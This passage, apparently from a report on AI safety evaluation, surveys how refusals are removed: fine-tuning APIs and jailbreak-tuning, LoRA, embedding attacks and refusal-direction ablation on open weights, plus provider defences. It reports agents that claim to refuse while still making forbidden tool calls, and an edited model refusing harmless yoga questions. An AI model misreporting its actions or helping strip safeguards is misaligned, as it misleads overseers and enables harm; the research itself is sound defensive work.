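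Even a test with tools can give the wrong result if the grader reads only the text. Some of the browser agents studied by Kumar and colleagues apologised, said they couldn't help, and carried on with the task. Cartagena and Teixeira looked for this mismatch in six hosted models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by comparing each model's final message with its tool calls in the same run. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 79.3% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with at least one forbidden call, compared with 7.2% of Claude's. In most of the test's settings, any call to a tool that accessed sensitive data counted as forbidden. A model may therefore have made some of these calls to check the situation before refusing, but it had still requested the data.

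A low rate of unsafe calls can also be misleading, because a model that rarely uses tools has few chances to make one. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, but it used no tools at all in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Command R7B's low score in the other test was also partly due to infrequent tool use. It used tools for only 40% of harmless requests and 11% of harmful ones, and every call it made for a harmful request was unsafe.

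An application developer can change the result without access to the model's weights. In tests by Cartagena and Teixeira, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden tool calls in 73% of runs when the system prompt included safety instructions, and in 16% when the prompt encouraged tool use. Blocking forbidden calls didn't measurably reduce how often models attempted them, but it kept private data out of their answers.

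Chat results can't replace any of these measurements, even as a rough estimate. In the tests by Rodríguez and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B each refused about 94% of harmful requests in chat. When told to use the tools, Gemma still refused 78%, but Llama refused 10%.

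## Fine-tuning APIs: removing refusals with few examples

A fine-tuning API lets a customer change a model's parameters, whereas tools, documents and long prompts change only its input. The customer uploads example conversations, the provider trains the model on them, and the customer uses the new version through the provider's interface without receiving its weights. Most customers do this to teach a model a house style, an output format or a specialised task. But the same process can teach a model to stop refusing harmful requests, and in 2023 several teams found that this takes very few examples.

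### How a few examples change a model

Each example consists of a prompt and the answer the customer would like to get. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. If $s_i$ is the system prompt, $u_i$ the user's message and $a_i$ the desired answer in example $i$, the training looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the parameters $\theta$ that makes the desired answers as probable as possible:

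$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Some services, including Google's for Gemini, leave the original parameters unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the model's calculations. The adapter shifts the model's answers towards the examples, much as changing the original parameters would.

Fine-tuning pushes up the score of each token in an example in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so it pushes hardest on the least likely tokens. Suppose a harmful example opens with a compliant token that the model gives a 1% probability, and continues with tokens that it gives 90% once the answer is under way. The push is then 0.99 on the opening token but only 0.1 on each later one. The later tokens need little adjustment because the model already has the knowledge they express.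 If complying and refusing are the only options at the first token, raising the score for complying by 7 relative to refusing takes its probability from 1% to 92%. The larger push on the opening fits the 2024 work on shallow safety alignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the first few tokens most.

The 2023 experiments were alarming because the model also complied with requests it had never seen in training. A model that complied only with the requests in its training examples would be of little use to an attacker.

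### The first experiments

Qi and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo only on requests that were not in the training data. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested a stronger model, GPT-4, in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of refusal training.) Pelrine and colleagues tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table covers the experiments that used openly harmful examples.

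| Experiment | Model | Harmful examples | Cost | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under $0.20 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | Not reported | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | Under $245, including preparing the data | 6.8% | 94.9% |
| Pelrine and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 10 | Not reported | 63.7% | 89.6% |
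| Pelrine and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 100 | Not reported | 63.7% | 91.9% |
| Pelrine and colleagues | GPT-4 | 10 or 100 | Not reported | 0.8% | OpenAI's screening rejected the data |

GPT-3.5's "before" figures, 1.8% and 63.7%, differ mainly because the teams prompted the model differently. Pelrine and colleagues followed each request with the beginning of a harmful answer, inside the user's message. This is a weak form of prefilling, and the untuned GPT-3.5 often complied, though GPT-4 almost never did. The teams also used different sets of requests. Fine-tuning raised the first figure by 87 points and the second by 26, a difference that the similar "after" figures don't show.

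The 94.9% for GPT-4 also calls for caution. Zhan and colleagues drew their 59 test requests at random from the same pool as the training requests, most of which came from AdvBench, a set with many near-duplicates. They also counted an answer as a success even if it tried to dissuade the user. The 16 harder requests they wrote separately are a better test of how far the compliance spread. The fine-tuned GPT-4 answered ten of these directly and the other six after a few turns of conversation. The original model kept refusing those six under the same multi-turn prompting.

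The tuned GPT-4 remained nearly as capable as before, even though its training answers were written by an uncensored Llama 2 model much weaker than GPT-4. It scored 81.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 82.0% for the original and 69.0% for GPT-3.5. On three other tests of reasoning and mathematics, it lost two or three points. GPT-4 evidently learned to comply from the training answers but still used its own knowledge to respond.

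Most of the $245 went to preparing data, and the fine-tuning itself cost about $63. Qi and colleagues' 20 cents covers only fine-tuning, so it isn't directly comparable to the $245, but neither amount is much of an obstacle to an attacker.

Fine-tuning can also add behaviour that has little to do with refusals. Pelrine and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4 that spread misinformation about a politician, disclosed private email addresses or put malicious links into code. A test that counts only answers to harmful requests could miss all three. In two of these cases, the likely victim would be a user other than the customer who trained the model.

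### When the training data is harmless

Some of the same teams found that training on harmless data made models less safe, so honest customers may damage a model's safeguards without noticing. Qi and colleagues used Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions and answers. Pelrine and colleagues used part of Alpaca, passages from books for the model to continue, and safe answers to sensitive questions, such as a reply rejecting a racist premise.

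| Model and team | Harmless training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (Qi and colleagues) | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (Qi and colleagues) | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat (Qi and colleagues) | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat (Qi and colleagues) | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4 (Pelrine and colleagues) | 1,000 Alpaca examples | 0.8% | 1.3% |
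| GPT-4 (Pelrine and colleagues) | 10,000 book passages | 0.8% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4 (Pelrine and colleagues) | Book passages and Alpaca | 0.8% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4 (Pelrine and colleagues) | 100 safe answers to sensitive questions | 0.8% | 71.2% |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly weakens the model's refusals, but much less than fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. The most striking figure, 80.8%, is also the most fragile, because it depends on adding the beginning of an answer. With plain requests, the same model gave harmful answers only 3.5% of the time, so an honest customer testing it that way would have found little wrong.

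Why would harmless data do this? There are several explanations, and they don't exclude one another.

One possible explanation is forgetting. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on something new, and refusing may be one of those skills. As this explanation predicts, Qi and colleagues found that training settings that make larger or noisier changes to the parameters generally did more damage to the model's safety. But training for longer did not reliably make the model more harmful. They suspect that the model had overfitted by then, which also made it worse at giving harmful answers.

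Another explanation is that developers have to balance helpfulness against caution, and training on a data set in which the assistant always complies upsets that balance. Alpaca's effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 fits this well. GPT-4's results fit less well, because a thousand compliant Alpaca answers changed almost nothing, whereas book passages, which contain no instructions to obey, had a clear effect. The damage from safe answers to sensitive questions seems easier to explain this way. Those answers may have taught GPT-4 to engage with questions that sound harmful instead of declining them, although nobody tested this by training a version on refusals to the same questions.

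Pelrine and colleagues cite a third idea, from Jain and colleagues, that fine-tuning puts only a thin "wrapper" around a model's underlying abilities. On this view, refusal training adds one wrapper, and harmless fine-tuning replaces it with a neutral one. This explains why the change is fast and why the model keeps its capabilities. It also fits the results of fine-tuning on book passages, which seemed to weaken GPT-4's helpfulness as well as its refusals. The model repeated the question or answered evasively on many test requests, and adding Alpaca restored the helpfulness without the refusals. However, a customer would want to know which harmless data will do damage, and the wrapper idea doesn't predict that.

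Similarity to harmful examples might help predict how much harmless fine-tuning examples weaken a model's safety. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by He and colleagues in which the harmless examples most similar to harmful ones did the most damage. In the paper's own related comparison, three of four models followed this pattern and GPT-4o mini showed the opposite.

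Fine-tuning also weakens refusals more on some subjects than on others. In all of Qi and colleagues' experiments with harmless data, refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than the rest, perhaps because the original refusal training covered those areas less thoroughly. An average over all categories would hide these differences. A developer who knew about them could strengthen the weak areas before letting customers fine-tune the model.

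*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that models often refuse far fewer harmful requests after training for a specialised field. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) describes a deliberate attack that uses only harmless examples. The attack reduced safety scores by more than 60% on average, and its targets included three closed-source models. Ordinary harmless fine-tuning did not have this effect in the comparison runs, so the result is better evidence about attackers than about the risk to a careless customer.

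### Teaching a model to fall for a jailbreak

Murphy and colleagues, most of them at FAR.AI, combined fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts. Plain harmful fine-tuning trains a model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Jailbreak-tuning also adds a jailbreak or some other phrase to each harmful request in the training data, and the attacker uses the same addition when prompting the tuned model. The model learns to comply when a request contains that addition.

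Researchers tested the strongest models that customers of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could fine-tune at the time. These included GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, which was available for fine-tuning through Amazon's cloud service. Each training set contained 100 harmful examples, and a fine-tuning job on a hosted model cost about $50 on average. For GPT-4.1, the whole process took less than an hour, including ten minutes of an engineer's work.

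The main experiment compared ten conditions on 60 requests, with StrongREJECT as the grader. The researchers tried the untuned models with and without jailbreaks, and did the same with models that had trained on plain harmful examples. The remaining four conditions were forms of jailbreak-tuning, with different kinds of addition:

- a trigger phrase that had nothing to do with the request;
- an innocent instruction about the style of the answer;
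- a demand for the answer in a form that refusal training covers less well, such as a less common language;
- an appeal that sets the model's helpfulness against its caution.

Only the last kind of attack scored close to the maximum on every model. On GPT-4o, plain harmful training scored about 0.35, and adding just a style instruction raised the score to at least 0.7. Strong published jailbreaks used without fine-tuning, including Best-of-N, scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models.

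The claim that fine-tuning teaches susceptibility rests on one comparison. When Murphy and colleagues used the jailbreaks on models trained on plain harmful examples, they got only part of the effect. The attack reached full strength only when the model had seen the jailbreak during training, so the full effect can't be explained by jailbreaks simply working better on models whose refusals are already weak. None of the ten conditions tested a jailbreak-tuned model on plain requests, so it is unclear how much of the compliance depends on the learned prompt and how much is general.

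Jailbreaks that worked better on untuned models also tended to produce more harmful models after jailbreak-tuning. If this pattern holds, a developer could use quick prompt tests to identify the weaknesses that matter most for fine-tuning, and results from the chat tier would help predict results at a higher tier. Murphy and colleagues caution that they had few data points, especially for jailbreaks that work well on their own. They also don't know why adding something unrelated to safety would make the attack stronger, and in their tests on two small open-weight models it didn't always do so.

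Jailbreak-tuning mostly preserved the models' capabilities. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored about the same on MMLU as before. GPT-4.1 mini got worse, but it did under every kind of fine-tuning tested. StrongREJECT doesn't check whether an answer is correct, and MMLU contains no harmful tasks, so neither test directly measures how much the tuned models would help a criminal. Since general ability mostly survived, though, it would be unwise to count on the tuning making them much less useful for crime.

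Murphy and colleagues also say that newer models were more vulnerable than older ones in several cases. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more susceptible than Gemini 1.5 Flash. A handful of models from a few companies can't establish a trend, but these cases are some evidence against hoping that better models will solve the problem by themselves. They advise developers to assume that anyone who can fine-tune a model can get a version without refusals, and to test before release whether such a version could do severe harm.

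Tests on open-weight models released in 2024 gave similar results. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after standard fine-tuning on harmful data, attacks on a small Gemma 2 model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model succeeded more than 70% of the time on all three of its benchmarks. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost its refusals to the same degree.

### Where a provider can intervene

Every job on a fine-tuning service passes through the provider's hands, so the provider has several chances to prevent or limit the damage.

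The simplest defense is to restrict who may fine-tune and what they control. In the 2023 experiments, customers had little control over the training procedure, but fine-tuning still removed the refusals. Limiting the service to known customers makes abuse easier to trace and punish, but it also shuts out honest newcomers.

Providers can also screen the training data. Microsoft automatically checks a customer's data when it arrives, and if it finds harmful content, it stops the job and names the types of harm. Screening methods vary widely in how much they catch. When Qi and colleagues ran three public moderation tools on the answers in their 100 harmful examples, the best one flagged 27%, but GPT-4 gave all 100 examples its highest harm rating. OpenAI's own screening at the time flagged none of them. After Zhan and colleagues reported their attack to OpenAI, it began filtering some harmful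 inputs. Their data still passed at first, but Pelrine and colleagues later found that OpenAI blocked it for GPT-4. An attack success rate for a fine-tuning service can therefore go out of date within weeks, even if the model stays the same.

Screening also has drawbacks for honest customers, because the provider must inspect data that may be private or commercially valuable. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, OpenAI customers complain that the company rejected training files they considered clean and did not clearly explain why. Researchers have also found limits to screening training examples one at a time.

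The provider can mix safety examples, which are harmful requests paired with refusals, into the customer's training data. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers to 91.8% of requests. Adding 10 safety examples reduced this to 72.1%, 50 reduced it to 26.4%, and 100 reduced it to 23.0%, which is still about 13 times the original model's rate. When the training data was the harmless Alpaca dataset, 250 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and using more hardly helped.

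Changing the training procedure might work better. One such method is the constraint on early tokens from the 2024 work. A newer one, *RefusalGuard*, aims to preserve the internal structure behind a model's refusals while the customer's data changes other things. It kept refusals high in tests where two earlier defences, including circuit breakers, helped only partly. A provider could also repair a model after fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* proposes copying the original model's refusal signal into the tuned model's weights. Like the early-token constraint, both newer methods suit a hosted service much better than an open-weight release.

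After training, the provider can test the tuned model before the customer gets to use it. According to the safety section of OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company assesses every tuned model in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm and illicit acts, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. None of the 13 is specifically about biological weapons or cyberattacks, so those presumably fall under broader categories. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and measures how much harmful content it produces.

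Testing the fine-tuned model catches damage from harmless data, which screening for harmful content would miss. But the results can be wrong in either direction. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reports that a model failed after training on data and settings that had passed earlier. A reply says OpenAI had released an update to prevent a recurrence. Conversely, Qi and colleagues demonstrated that a model can pass a safety test and still give harmful answers under conditions the test doesn't cover.

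The provider's last safeguard is to filter the tuned model's outputs, which it can do because the model still runs on its servers. Fine-tuning the model doesn't change a separate filter, so the filter may be the main protection left once the model stops refusing. Evaluators who test safeguards at this tier should therefore report whether filters were running, so that readers can tell whether the test measured the model alone or the whole service.

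### What customers can fine-tune in late 2026

Few customers can still fine-tune OpenAI's leading models as the 2023 teams did. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, which date from April 2025, as models for supervised fine-tuning. Since July 2026, the company has refused training jobs from new users and from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop accepting jobs from the remaining customers on 6 January 2027 and shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, along with all tuned versions of them, on 14 January. Some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep a model running for longer.

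Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, still offers fine-tuning for some somewhat older ones. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a company blog post, said that current customers could continue fine-tuning both models.

Google is moving in the opposite direction. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash to illustrate the process and recommends at least 100 to 500 training examples. Access may depend on the model, since one customer asked in the forum thread *Allowlist request* for permission to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which wasn't among the available options. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists both models as available for reinforcement learning, and says that running a tuned version of any model from Gemini 3 onwards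 costs 1.5 times the normal price. Google added reinforcement learning fine-tuning to its web console as a preview feature in September 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The notes also announce the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is not on the list of models for reinforcement learning.

Google also fine-tunes open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 for customers, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. Any screening by Google does little to stop a determined attacker, who can download the same model and train it elsewhere.

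The newest hosted models that Murphy and colleagues attacked in their published work were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Google's cloud service did not screen training data at the time. The scores from those attacks may not hold for Gemini 3.5 Flash, because it is a later model and the service's safeguards may have changed since then.

Reinforcement learning also needs different safeguards from the ones researchers have tested most. The customer supplies prompts and a function that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the model writes the answers itself, the customer's files contain no example answers to screen, and what the model learns depends largely on the scoring function. The provider therefore has more reason to test the finished model and filter its answers. OpenAI removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals with this kind of training,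 but it had the full weights and no provider to get past, so its result doesn't show that a customer could do the same through Google's service.

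## Full weights: removing refusals from inside the model

Someone who has a model's weights can run it on their own computers, without a provider's filters, logs or bans. They can make as many attempts as their computing budget allows, and can read and change the model's internal signals while it runs.

Developers also can't recall published weights once people have downloaded them, whereas a provider that learns of a jailbreak can update or withdraw a hosted model. Downloaded copies keep their refusal training, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes it as often easy to reverse with access to the weights. An attacker can fine-tune the model, edit its weights or activations directly, or change the numbers that represent the prompt.

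### Fine-tuning without a provider

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned what had been the most capable open-weight model at its release. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter. Where a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, the adapted layer computes

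$$h = Wx + BAx$$

$A$ and $B$ are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than $W$. If $W$ has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ might contain 128,000 between them. By also storing $W$ at lower precision, Lermen and colleagues could train the 70-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor. They spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data.

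The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions (95%), and the fine-tuned one refused 5 (0.6%). The score on the knowledge test MMLU rose from 62% to 63% after fine-tuning. The change in refusals also extended to copyright, a subject missing from the training data. Adding 103 copyright questions raised the fine-tuned model's refusal rate only to 1.9%. Refusal rates don't measure how useful the answers were.

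The cost soon fell much further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes for under $2.50, using standard methods. Newer methods cut the time to 30 minutes, and to one minute for the 8-billion-parameter version. The attacker can then share the adapter, a file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone can add to their own copy of the model.

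Expert hours are therefore a poor measure of protection at this tier, since only the first attacker has to spend them.

### Attacks on the input embeddings

A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Someone typing text can use only the embeddings of tokens in the model's vocabulary, so GCG, the gradient search, has to test one token swap after another. Someone with the weights can give the model any list of numbers, including ones that don't correspond to any token.

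In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) placed such numbers after each harmful request and adjusted them gradually to make a compliant opening more likely. They had the same goal as a GCG attacker but could follow the gradient directly, because the numbers didn't have to correspond to real tokens. The model's weights stayed unchanged.

When the researchers fitted a separate attack to each request, they got at least one apparent success during the search on 99.4% to 100% of requests for all four models they tested. In one comparison, the success rate was 68.5% when they judged only the first response with the target opening, and 100% when they counted every response. A single set of numbers fitted to half of the requests also worked at some point on nearly all of the other half.

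Schwinn and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained no known refusal phrase, which tends to overstate harm. But a separate classifier also rated the responses as significantly more toxic for most of the models. The researchers found that the attack needed less computation than fine-tuning and succeeded at least as often.

An attacker can't run an embedding attack through an interface that accepts only text, so a hosted model's resistance to prompts shows little about its resistance to embedding attacks. Resistance to fine-tuning isn't enough to stop these attacks either, because they don't change the model's weights.

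### The refusal direction

At each layer, a model represents every token as a vector of activations, often thousands of numbers long. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of these vectors that controls refusal. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

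$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Averaging removes much of what varies between requests, such as the exact topic, and leaves what separates the two groups. The researchers did this at many places in the model and chose the vector that best controlled refusal while changing little else.

To remove it, they used projection. Any vector $x$ is the sum of a part that points along $r$ and a part at right angles to it. If $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, subtracting the first part gives

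$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

The operation is similar to casting a shadow on the floor at noon, which keeps an object's length and width but loses its height. In two dimensions, take $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (5, 10)$. The part of $x$ along $\hat{r}$ has length $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 10 = 11$, and removing it leaves $(-1.6, 1.2)$, which has no component along $\hat{r}$. This example loses half of the information, but a model with thousands of dimensions loses only one of them.

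Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from every token's activations at every layer. Editing the weights once so that no layer writes in that direction has exactly the same effect. The method involves no training or examples of harmful answers, and cost less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

The experiments covered 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but removing the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

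Removing refusals hardly changed the models' general ability. For the largest model in each family, scores on MMLU and on school maths problems changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. That test includes questions about conspiracies and misinformation, which are close to subjects models often refuse to discuss.

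The measured success rate depended heavily on a detail of the test. HarmBench's rules call for each model's default system prompt, and Llama 2's contains safety instructions. Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on 159 HarmBench requests with and without it:

| Edited model | Success with the default system prompt | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
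| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Keeping the system prompt makes sense when testing a hosted service, because the operator may control the prompt. But anyone who can edit the weights can also delete the prompt, so the right-hand column is the relevant one for Llama 2. A reader who saw only the 4.4% figure would think the attack had failed on the largest model.

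The refusal direction may also help explain some text-only attacks. In a small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues found that text from an adversarial search strongly suppressed this direction, while random text of the same length did not. The parts of the model that normally responded to the harmful request shifted their attention to the added text. They tested only one model and one piece of adversarial text, but the result suggests that a prompt can temporarily produce some of the effects of a permanent weight edit.

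### Whether one direction is enough

Removing one direction stopped most refusals in those 13 models, but that doesn't show that refusal consists of a single direction. Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and left open what the direction represents. It could be something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues later found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction still marks the request as harmful. Evidence from prefilling similarly suggests that information about harm can survive even when the model complies.

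*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, unclear requests and tasks the model can't do. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were closer to one another than to the rest. But adding any of these directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Removing a direction left other components of refusal in place. The paper's proposed explanation is that the different kinds of refusal share a core, while smaller, specific components shape the style of the refusal.

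Removing the shared core may be enough for an attacker, but the extra structure matters to someone testing a model. If the model still refuses after the tester removes one direction, its refusals may depend on other components, and a different edit or a few minutes of fine-tuning could still stop the refusals. Researchers still use the single-direction method on newer models. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it to Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

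### The gap between models with and without safeguards

A model that has lost its refusals is dangerous only if it knows something dangerous. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined the two by multiplying the share of harmful requests a model complies with, $c$, by its accuracy on related knowledge questions, $a$. The safety gap is how much this product rises when someone removes the safeguards:

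$$\text{safety gap} = c_{\text{after}}\, a_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}\, a_{\text{before}}$$

They measured it on Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples or by removing the refusal direction, although they couldn't use the second method on the 405-billion-parameter model. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of harmful biology requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest.

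The gap therefore grows with size even if the safeguards fail equally badly in every model. With compliance rising from 5% to 95% in both cases, it would be about 0.50 at 55% accuracy and 0.77 at 85%. A test of only the original models would miss this, because their scores stayed low and roughly flat as size increased. (One exception, Llama 3.3 70B, was more compliant to begin with.)

The exact size of the gap is unreliable. The knowledge questions were harmless and had four answer options, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing and appear to have some dangerous capability. A model may also be worse at answering open-ended harmful questions than at choosing between options. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and note that they tested only two model families.

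How the safeguards were removed also affected the quality of the answers. Fine-tuned models typically did 10 to 30 percentage points worse on harmless trivia questions, though larger models lost less. Removing the refusal direction made little difference. The multiple-choice scores didn't show the damage from fine-tuning. A tester who used only fine-tuning might therefore underestimate what an attacker could get from the same model.

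### Removing refusals and adding capability

Removing refusals gives an attacker access to capabilities the model already has. Training the model on new material or with new tools can make it more capable, but that takes more expertise and money. OpenAI tested both on gpt-oss before its release. For these tests, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a strong technical team, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, though not enough to build a comparable model from scratch.

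In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding access to a web browser. The retrained model did well on written questions but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. In outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

The cybersecurity tasks were a cleaner test of added capability because the original gpt-oss never refused them. The researchers trained it on 264 hacking challenges, but its score on harder ones rose only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model they tested failed every task unless it received hints. Most failures came from general problems such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, not from a lack of hacking knowledge. The browser hardly helped either, since the model didn't try to use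 it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%.

OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even this training did not bring gpt-oss to the company's "High" risk threshold in either field. That finding depends on how well OpenAI's attempt represents the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, that their tools were simple, and that further pretraining on biology might have achieved more. They also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models without retraining those models, and so underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

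Another problem with judging a release by how much it adds to models already available is that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually pass a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering the absolute risk as well.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Some recent open-weight models have little refusal training to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. When the UK AI Security Institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a cyber task, but a few repeated attempts got past these refusals. These models would have a safety gap close to zero on such tasks. A small gap can thus mean that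 the safeguards are hard to remove, that the model knows little, or that it had hardly any safeguards to begin with.

The strength of a hosted model's safeguards matters most while no open-weight model can do the same things. Once one can, an attacker may not need to break the hosted model. Estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up depend on what researchers measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days between each open-weight release and the first day a public closed model had reached the same score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had been released. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

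The lag in cybersecurity seems to be longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models were 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI's general index had shown an average lag of four months between January and May. The UK AI Security Institute's earlier tests put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short cyber tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models in 2025. The institute cautioned that its result for GLM-5.2 doesn't predict whether future open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber skill that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

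A model that is months behind can still be harmful. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. They did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each.

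## Safeguards built to survive access to the weights

Ordinary refusals offer little protection once a model's weights are public, so some researchers have tried to build safeguards that an attacker can't easily undo. Many of these make refusals harder to train away. Others target the knowledge behind a harmful answer, because a model that lacks this knowledge can't help much even after it stops refusing. Developers can try to remove the knowledge from a finished model, train the model to resist relearning it, or keep it out of the training data.

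The usual test of this knowledge is WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons, not instructions for making them. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. A tamper-resistant safeguard should keep the score low even after an attacker with a stated budget has changed the model.

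### Unlearning

Unlearning trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject. A common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activations towards a random vector on text about that subject, while keeping its activations on other text as they were. The model can then no longer use its knowledge of the subject, but that knowledge may still be in its weights.

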